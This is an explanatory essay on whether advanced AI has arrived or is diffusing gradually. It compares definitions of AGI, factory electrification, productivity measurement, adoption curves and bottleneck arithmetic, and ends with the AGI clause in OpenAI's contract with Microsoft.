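# Has Advanced AI Arrived, or Is It Spreading Gradually? How to Judge the Claims

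## What it means for AI to arrive and for it to spread

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming, reading medical scans and proving theorems. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, a growing number of executives, investors and officials have said that advanced AI is already here and has opened a new economic era. Such statements are arrival claims, meaning claims that AI has crossed a threshold that begins a new economic or historical period. Others, many of them economists, describe the same years as diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions after someone has invented it and made it into products. They expect AI to spread like electricity and computers, which took decades to change how most people worked.

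Part of this disagreement comes from the word "arrived", which can refer to what a model can do, whether the products built on it work reliably, how many people use them and for how much of their work, or whether the economy has changed. Showing that AI has arrived in one of these senses does not show that it has arrived in the others. For example, AI can pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, but *AI as Normal Technology* points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

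Students of innovation divide the path from laboratory to economy into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor expects AI's effects to unfold over decades, pairs these stages with ways of measuring them. Invention produces a new capability, such as the large language model, a program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Researchers test capabilities with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. Innovation turns the capability into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Researchers can test the product with an uplift study, an experiment that compares people working with and without it. Diffusion starts when people begin using the product, which surveys can measure. It continues while firms, laws and habits adjust, and only then do economic indicators change much.

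A system can be capable of a job without being reliable at it. Suppose it gets each step right 95 percent of the time and never catches its own mistakes. It will finish a 20-step job without error about 36 percent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). At 99 percent per step, the figure is 82 percent. That may be enough for a demonstration, which needs only one good run, but not for a payroll department, which needs nearly every run to be good. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that one system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially a task with many steps. The paper recommends testing the whole system, including its harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory and handles its requests. It acknowledges that a model will then seem more intelligent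 whenever someone gives it a better harness, much as a person would with a calculator. It adds that no cognitive test replaces a trial on the actual work when deciding whether to deploy a system.

The use of AI also has a breadth, meaning how many use it at all, and a depth, meaning how intensively they use it. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American manufacturing plants and found that 22.8 percent used any AI in 2021. The figure was far lower when they weighted plants by intensity of use. Headlines about adoption usually report only the first kind of figure, even though the economic effect depends heavily on how intensively AI is used.

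### Definitions of AGI

Many arrival claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Gubrud used it to mean a machine that rivals the human brain and that people can use wherever a job would otherwise need human intelligence. These have since become two separate ideas of AGI.

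Cognitive definitions compare AI's mental abilities with those of people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence testing, gives each a weight of 10 percent, and counts a total of 100 percent as AGI. Two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), scored 27 and 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues use a slightly different list of ten faculties and don't combine the results into a single score. They propose giving the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then showing where the system falls among those people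 on each faculty. Neither method measures economic change, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or diffusion.

Economic definitions are based on work instead. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The autonomy requirement excludes systems that need a person to check each step. But "most" could refer to jobs, tasks or the total wage bill, and the charter does not specify whether physical work counts. OpenAI gave AGI less weight in a new statement of principles in 2026, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported.

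In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how readily a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By this definition, a system that mastered a thousand tasks through vast amounts of practice could rank below one that learns an unfamiliar game from three examples. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the word "general" here, because Chollet accepts that even human cognition is general only in a limited sense. But it credits definitions of this type with giving researchers something clear to measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks.

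"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by this effect, so using it doesn't require deciding what a mind is, and no benchmark could confirm that the change has happened. Many narrower systems could together cause such a change without any one of them meeting a definition of AGI.

The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test a strong arrival claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on capability levels, psychological testing or learning efficiency did not, and the economic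 definitions could not be applied without evidence that machines had replaced labour. A single author did all the scoring and AI has improved a great deal since, so the individual verdicts should carry little weight now, but the disagreement between them is harder to dismiss. Aguilera Briones also observes that whoever sets the definition determines when arrival can be announced, and that this moment affects company valuations and can trigger or delay regulation.

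### Electric motors in American factories

Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if it is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth temporarily, while it spreads, but a general-purpose technology can keep renewing that boost. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find suggestive evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is a general-purpose technology. But the label is easy to overuse. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reviewed lists of such technologies, from the waterwheel to the laser, and wondered whether history had been long enough for so many to have been revolutionary.

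The standard example is factory electrification, which the economic historian David (1990) used in *The Dynamo and the Computer* as a precedent for the slow payoff from computing. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electricity had to replace. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

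Factories probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For years afterwards, owners mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. From the 1890s, some adopted "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. "Unit drive" put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

Redesigning the factory brought larger gains than cheaper power did. Energy for driving machines was usually 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even a large saving on it made little difference to the total. Without shafts, a manager could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. Devine cites F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor who in 1901 summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

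Even with reports like that in print, the change took a generation. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, just over half in 1919 and about 78 percent in 1929. Productivity growth picked up later still. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. In American manufacturing, by David and Wright's account, it had been below 1 percent a year for some three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it was more than 5 percent a year.

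David and Wright argue that owners waited mainly because their old plants still worked, and scrapping a usable building full of shafts did not pay. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only from about 1914 to 1917, and the investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms an opportunity to build new plants. David and Wright also warn that the motor was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade before, and employers were reorganising their workforces at the same time.

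The year electricity arrived depends on what counts as arrival. Reliable motors of useful size were on sale by 1885, but electric drive didn't pass half of factory capacity until around 1919, and the surge in productivity came in the 1920s. A claim in 1885 that the electrical age had arrived would have been right about the motor but about 35 years early about the economy.

AI may not follow that timetable. Much of it reaches users through computers and internet connections they already have, and its adoption so far has been much faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives another reason, which is that AI systems may be able to speed up their own integration, whereas electric motors could not help anyone redesign a factory.

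### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

Computers produced a similar puzzle. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," the economist Robert Solow wrote in a 1987 *New York Times* book review (Stand Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). The mismatch became known as Solow's paradox. Some economists doubted that there was much to explain. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed one argument for this view, that computers were still too small a share of the capital stock to be "everywhere" in an economic sense. Others suspected that the statistics were missing improvements in quality, or that the technology was less important than its admirers believed.

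Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, offer an explanation that starts from how economists calculate total factor productivity. They obtain it as a remainder:

g_A = g_Y − a_K·g_K − a_L·g_L

Here g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, a_K and a_L are the shares of capital and labour in the value of output, and g_A is the remaining growth. g_A is accurate only if statisticians count all inputs and outputs. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on things statisticians don't count, such as redesigned procedures, retrained staff and new ways of managing.

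A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work. Output drops to 90 units, so measured output per worker falls by 10 percent, even though those ten people are building something valuable. The next year all 100 return to production, and the new process yields 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent, which overstates the improvement because the calculation leaves out the work that went into the redesign. Across an economy, measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, and the error plotted over time looks roughly like a J.

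In a revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure after accounting for this kind of hidden investment. The effect was strongest for software, and small but growing for AI.

The early dip is sometimes a real loss of productivity rather than an accounting illusion. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021 and found that those adopting AI lost productivity at first, with half-finished goods piling up in their plants. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average, but that average leaves out the firms that did not get through them. The data predate ChatGPT, so they concern industrial AI, not chatbots or agents.

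The J-curve theory is convenient for anyone selling AI because it predicts flat productivity in the early years, which is also what a useless tool would produce. Telling the two apart requires evidence of the unrecorded investment that the theory assumes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer this investment from share prices. When a firm's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they attribute the difference to intangible assets. This works only if investors have valued the firm correctly, which is in dispute during a boom.

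### The adoption curve

Adoption often follows an S-shape, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last holdouts come round. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

If adoption follows a logistic curve, then k(t − t0) = ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of adopters at time t, t0 is the date at which half have adopted, and k sets the speed. The right-hand side is ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, at 5 percent adoption and zero at 50 percent. Going from 5 to 50 percent therefore takes 2.94/k years, which is 9.8 years if k is 0.3 and 2.9 years if k is 1. Factory electrification took about twenty years to go from 5 to 50 percent, so its k was roughly 0.15. The dispute over whether AI is spreading "like electricity" is partly about the value of k.

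The formula assumes that everybody adopts in the end. To drop that assumption, put a ceiling L in place of the 1 on top of the fraction. While adoption is still far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exactly L·exp(−k·t0)·exp(k·t), which is plain exponential growth. L and t0 appear there only as a product, so a low ceiling with an early midpoint gives practically the same early figures as a high ceiling with a late one. Here are two invented technologies that both start at 1 percent:

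| Year | Ceiling 100%, k = 0.50 | Ceiling 30%, k = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 15 | 95% | 30% |

Few surveys could distinguish 6.9 percent from 6.7, yet one of these technologies becomes nearly universal and the other stalls at under a third. The yearly gain peaks when adoption reaches half its ceiling, and until the gains visibly start to shrink, a forecast of the ceiling depends mostly on the forecaster's assumptions. AI is even harder to forecast because the product keeps changing, so the ceiling for this year's version may not hold for the next.

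### Interested testimony

Because the data are so ambiguous, people rely on statements from those who build, sell, fund or regulate AI, nearly all of whom have something at stake. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it turns out false. For example, a chief executive who tells a conference that AGI will come within three years owes nobody anything if it does not. Cheap talk may still be true, and it is useful when speaker and listener want the same outcome, as when a passenger reads the map to a driver, but sellers and buyers rarely do.

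A costly signal is an action that would be expensive for someone who did not believe what it implies. A company that signs a fifteen-year data centre lease it cannot cancel will lose heavily if customers do not appear. But executives who spend shareholders' money and are paid either way risk much less than the size of the lease suggests, so it matters who would bear the loss. A costly signal is also evidence only that someone holds a belief, not that the belief is correct. Many sincere believers in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s invested their savings and lost them.

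A statement against interest is more credible because it harms the speaker's own position. For example, a software vendor gives up sales when it tells customers that its product misreads one invoice in ten. But it can be hard to tell what the speaker's interest is. When an AI company warns that its newest model is dangerously capable, the warning may frighten customers and invite regulation, but it also advertises how powerful the model is.

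## Two accounts: an ordinary technology or a break with the past

Commercial interest explains only part of the disagreement about AI, because people with no AI product to sell disagree too. Two widely discussed accounts came out within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes a future in which AI takes over AI research and, by the end of 2027, far surpasses people at nearly everything. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy over decades.

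Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI is minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restated their thesis as the claim that a long chain of causes connects a rise in AI's capabilities to its effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and better models alone cannot shorten every step in the chain. They acknowledge that many readers find this almost tautological. But the claim that the chain takes decades is substantial, and evidence can count for or against it.

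### What slows AI down

Some of the delay comes from turning a model into a dependable product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game harms no one. Developers of self-driving cars also learned through repeated trials, using each improvement in the software to drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But that took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so they had to expand their trials cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this gap between capability and reliability even where errors do less harm, as in customer service, because a company can't let an AI agent learn the job by failing its customers. Much of what an agent needs to know is also unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to repeat the process for itself.

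People then have to change how they work. By Narayanan's figures, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in its first two years on the market, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is the share of work hours multiplied by a 25 percent gain during those hours. The estimate is now old, but the same calculation applies to newer figures.

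Organisations and laws change even more slowly. Air traffic control runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up a part of the work that was not the bottleneck. In law and scientific research, competition can cancel the gain. For example, neither client in a lawsuit is better off if both sides can produce twice as many documents.

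They do not expect AGI to remove these delays all at once. Work becomes cheap once machines do it, so people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. "Most economically valuable work" would therefore refer to different work in 2040 than in 2025, and a system that qualified as AGI based on the work of 2025 might not qualify based on the work of 2040.

Much of this argument rests on precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly assume that AI will follow the usual patterns of diffusion unless there is specific evidence that it won't. That is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves open how much evidence would justify abandoning it.

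### Capability, power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor separate an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors, but technology lets them alter the climate, which their ancestors could not do. Similarly, a very capable AI system has little power if nobody gives it money, passwords or authority.

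Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit AI's power with methods that engineers already use for other machines and software, such as giving a program only the access its task requires, auditing its behaviour and installing automatic shut-offs. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it while it does so.

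This argument relies on firms not handing important decisions to systems that have failed at smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the companies with poor safety records mostly lost out. But they concede that social media was different, because its harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission in an argument about who will give power to machines.

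Their policy follows from the same view. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them, and favour measures that would help whichever account is right, such as reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and early-warning systems. They reject nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations by requiring licences or banning freely downloadable models. They argue that if everyone depends on a handful of models, one flaw or theft can do damage everywhere. They admit that spreading powerful models widely could make any superintelligence that appeared harder to control, so this part of the policy depends on their own forecast.

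The essay also contains two predictions that can be checked without waiting decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled people are already close to the best possible performance at both, unlike in chess, where a computer's speed is decisive.

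### Would AGI be a milestone?

A month after the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AGI is not a milestone". In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they write that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew at once that their device worked, and it affected the war within weeks. They argue that AGI would have no such unmistakable test, and that its effects would depend on products, training and laws that come later. A company's declaration that it has built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to act.

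They add that AGI could be identified only in retrospect. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, but a definition has to describe the system itself. Two equally capable systems could have very different effects, depending on what people built around them, so nobody could know at launch whether a system would transform the economy.

This is a convincing argument against treating an announcement as an economic event, but it works less well as a general rule about capabilities. A model that can find unknown security holes in common software requires an immediate response, whether or not anyone labels it AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves said in 2025 that they planned an early-warning system to detect when AI agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large effects in particular fields.

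In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia published "2026: This is AGI", which defined AGI as the ability to figure things out and attributed its arrival to agents that can work on a problem for a long time. Sequoia owns stakes in AI companies, so it gains if others agree. In February, four academics argued in a comment in *Nature* that AGI already exists. They said that general intelligence requires breadth and enough depth, but not perfection, since no person is good at everything either. The academics had less to gain, and their case is respectable if AGI is defined by cognitive ability. Both declarations are about what models can do, so one can accept them, and the similar talk of an "AGI era" around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later that year, and still expect the economy to take decades to change.

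### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

Programming has tested their account hardest. In April 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest. Fifteen months later, in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that AI was already writing most code. He took this as support for the framework, because employment of software engineers was still growing. An engineer's work has three layers of roughly equal size: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time spent writing, and the other two layers have expanded to fill the time saved.

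A larger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their thesis held even with self-improvement, but added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. By July 2026, that condition was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example.

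Narayanan did not accept the conclusion and told the audience that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He said the slowest stage, in which organisations restructure around a technology, had not really started even in software engineering. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor reported from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

In October, Unger and Narayanan moved from forecasting to advocacy in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They argued that developers can choose to build AI that works with people, and that too much research aims at replacing people. They also think full automation is unpromising on technical and economic grounds, though if that were certain, there would be less need to steer anyone away from it.

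### The case for a break

In *AI 2027*, the decisive changes happen inside an AI company. Its agents become better at programming than any human, then speed up the company's research, so each generation of models arrives sooner than the last. This avoids many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because the company can adopt its own models without waiting for customers, regulators or an industry that still uses old equipment. By the time the rest of the economy begins to reorganise, AI systems may be far more capable than the ones it was preparing for.

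Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system cannot overcome external limits by improving its own design. Even with a smarter model, people would still have to wait for the results of drug trials. This argument is strongest for medicine and other work that depends on slow physical events, and weakest for software and AI research, where an agent can often run the next test in minutes.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson, who has debated such scenarios for many years, questions a recent estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Hanson argues that even if the acceleration is real, it is mostly in mathematics and programming, and that a country could not get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling mathematical advice to the world, because there isn't enough demand. For progress in those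 fields to transform the economy, it has to carry over into many others.

*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026), a blog post arguing against the gradual view, reduces the dispute to whether AI can come to do everything people do, including managing other AI systems. It suggests paying enough people to record themselves doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings. If this works for every job, it also works for the jobs of installing AI, checking its output and redesigning the office around it. In a related objection, Mounk suggested to Narayanan that existing companies may be unable to reform themselves, but new ones could organise their work around AI from the start and take the older companies' customers.

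Radiology is evidence against the idea that capability alone determines whether AI replaces workers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years. The occupation is now projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan observes that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI. Patients, hospitals and courts may want a person to be accountable for the diagnosis. A better model alone does not end that demand, though it may fade as AI builds a track record.

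The remaining argument for a break with the past is that people are already adopting AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults in two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and chatbots are free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend with each. They also discount ChatGPT's gain of 100 million users in about two months, because it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Its growth picked up again later, so that slow year is weak evidence of a limit. Their argument about depth of use is stronger. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant access has probably made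 diffusion slightly faster, and that people are right to feel a pressure to decide about AI that they never felt about personal computers.

Some critics accept much of the timetable but object to the label "normal". *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably nearer right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that the important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that it would not be "normal" for machines to become able to replace people in most activities, however gradually this happened.

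The speed of the change and its eventual size are separate questions. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu forecast explosive economic growth, though they did not expect AGI until 2045 or later. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, when engines were one part of it alongside changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Erdil and Besiroglu founded a company that aims to automate all work, and Patel has invested in it, so all three would benefit if people believed the growth forecast.

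The break account is hardest to believe when it predicts how large the growth could be. *AI 2040*, a continuation of *AI 2027*, includes a path on which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026), a newsletter that finds the economics absurd, output on that path still grows by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. At 100 percent a year, an economy becomes 32 times as large in five years. Even if AI could do all the thinking, people or machines would have to build power stations and factories fast enough to support that growth.

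### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Both sides rely on the same piece of arithmetic, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes a share a of the work instantaneous. The rest still takes 100 × (1 − a) days, so the most the project can speed up is

speed-up = 1/(1 − a)

If a is 50 percent, the project finishes twice as fast. At 90 percent it finishes 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent 100 times.

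People who expect gradual change use the formula to show how limited the gain from an impressive tool can be. If writing code is a third of a software engineer's job, as Narayanan estimates, then making it instantaneous speeds up the whole job by at most 1.5 times. A company that says AI writes 90 percent of its code has automated at most 90 percent of that third, or 30 percent of the job, which speeds up the job by at most 1.43 times. In a project that used to take 100 days, deciding and checking would take about 67. If they grow to 80 days, even fully automated coding speeds up the project by only 1.25 times.

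People who expect a break focus on what happens when most tasks are already automated. Going from 50 to 60 percent automation raises the limit from 2 to 2.5 times, but going from 90 to 99 percent raises it from 10 to 100 times. Automation can therefore have modest effects for years and very large ones near the end, without any sudden jump in capability. The limit disappears once AI can do the last human tasks.

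Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale University, models an economy with AGI, in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which might include live theatre. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottlenecks, and growth then follows the supply of computing power. People may still have some supplementary work to themselves, but wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what they do, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. The paper takes AGI as given and describes the long run, so it gives no date for AGI or for these outcomes.

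The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which neither side can take for granted. When experiments cost almost nothing, researchers might run a thousand rough ones instead of thinking hard about which ten to run. This would replace slow human judgement with cheap computing, and could let them exceed the formula's limit. AI can also create work, since someone has to review the extra code. The main disagreement is over whether *a* can get close to 100 percent in jobs that involve physical things or require someone to take the blame.

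### Coordination between AI agents

*The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay published on 29 October 2026 by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and DeepMind's Shane Legg, gives an intermediate account. In a post about the essay, Imas observed that AI agents have improved exponentially while the broader economy seems almost unchanged. Imas argued that part of the reason is that people have been studying single agents, whereas the economy consists of competing organisations.

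Imas, Koh and Legg therefore propose two thresholds, one for competence (skill at individual tasks such as programming) and one for coordination (the ability of agents to work together). The economy changes differently depending on which threshold AI crosses, and they call AI "artificial superintelligence" only if it has crossed both. Most benchmarks do not yet track coordination, so a large economic change could begin with little sign of it in test scores.

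The cost of coordination limits the size of firms. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more activity inside it costs more than buying the result from outside. In large companies, the costs of coordination include meetings, managers and misunderstandings. If AI agents could coordinate at very low cost, firms might grow far beyond today's limits, and the economy would look quite different.

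The essay also predicts that AI will affect wages first, then employment and the structure of markets. *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"* (Kettmajer, 2026), an Italian account, describes the essay's thought experiment about an economy of only a few people, in which the pay of both specialists and coordinators falls. The price of having AI do the work becomes the standard price for that kind of work. For example, if AI can do an accountant's job for 25 dollars an hour, an employer who pays 40 can benefit without dismissing the accountant, by offering a smaller raise. If so, steady employment is weak evidence that AI is having no effect, which undercuts Narayanan's use of the figures for software engineers.

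Like the productivity J-curve, this theory gives AI developers a convenient explanation for why so little has changed, and two of its three authors work for an AI developer. But it makes a testable prediction, which could fail because employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff. They may instead respond to cheaper AI by hiring fewer people, and employment would then fall before pay.

Hanson draws the opposite conclusion from wages. If AI makes programmers much more productive, economists would expect programmers' total pay to rise, but it has not risen noticeably. This expectation assumes that customers buy a lot more software when it gets cheaper, and that AI assists programmers more than it replaces them. AI could raise pay by assisting workers or lower it by competing with them, so flat pay could mean that AI is having little effect or that the two effects cancel out. To distinguish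 these explanations, researchers would need to compare wages and hiring in the same occupations, and separate new hires from existing staff.

### What each account predicts

Surveys of experts are consistent with both accounts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap is weak evidence for slow diffusion, because rewording the question can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years, and the date for full automation had moved 48 years earlier in a single year.

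RAND also proposes events that should make people revise their assumptions about long timelines, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would bring the conditions for a break closer, but would not show that the wider economy had changed.

Interest rates offer a further test. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and firms that expect explosive growth want to borrow and build. If enough of them believed in a break, long-term interest rates after inflation should rise before the growth appears. The entries on interest rates below, and several others, are inferences from the arguments, not published forecasts.

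| | Ordinary technology | Coordination between agents | Break with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Many people try AI early, but organisations take decades to restructure around it | Single agents spread with limited effect; firms change shape once agents can work together | AI helps to install and manage itself, so intensive use spreads within years |
| Productivity | Gradual gains, as with electricity and computers | Little visible change at first, then a large one after agents cross the coordination threshold | Growth far above anything in the historical record |
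| Wages | Some occupations lose badly; most people keep working, with more time spent on specifying and checking | Wages fall before employment does | Pay may rise for the last human bottlenecks, then falls towards the cost of computing |
| Research speed | Faster in parts, but limited by experiments, human judgement and fashion in research | Depends on how well teams of agents cooperate, as well as on individual skill | Each generation of AI shortens the time to the next |
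| Long-term interest rates after inflation | No large rise on account of AI | A rise only when investors expect the coordination threshold soon | A large rise, beginning before the growth if investors see it coming |
| What would count against it | AI does open-ended research without people, and large firms hand whole departments to it within a few years | Jobs disappear in exposed occupations while pay there holds up, or agents coordinate well and firms barely change | AI does most AI research for several years, but neither AI progress nor economic growth speeds up much |

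## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract that put a price on AGI

Most statements about AGI have no direct consequences for the people who make them. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, was supposed to be different, because a finding that OpenAI had built AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The clause lasted from 2019 to April 2026, and the two companies rewrote it as the technology improved and the amount of money involved grew.

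### Technology short of AGI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and soon needed far more money for computing than donors were giving it. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, Fortune (2019) reported. The licence excluded AGI, so investors could profit from the less powerful products that came before it while the nonprofit kept control of AGI. The exclusion was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*.

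The contract became public only in 2026, during the trial of a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page agreement repeats the charter's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Only OpenAI's board could decide when a system met that definition. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft would then have kept the models it already had but risked losing all later ones, and it could not use OpenAI's research to build AGI itself.

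The contract gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers to train its next model, so a declaration would have been dangerous. Musk argued in a *Complaint* (2024) that this dependence had reversed OpenAI's incentive. OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days with a mostly new board. Musk claimed that the new members had "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, because delay preserved Microsoft's licence. Court documents later gave this claim some support. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but GeekWire found text messages in which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and a colleague rejected board candidates whom Altman was considering.

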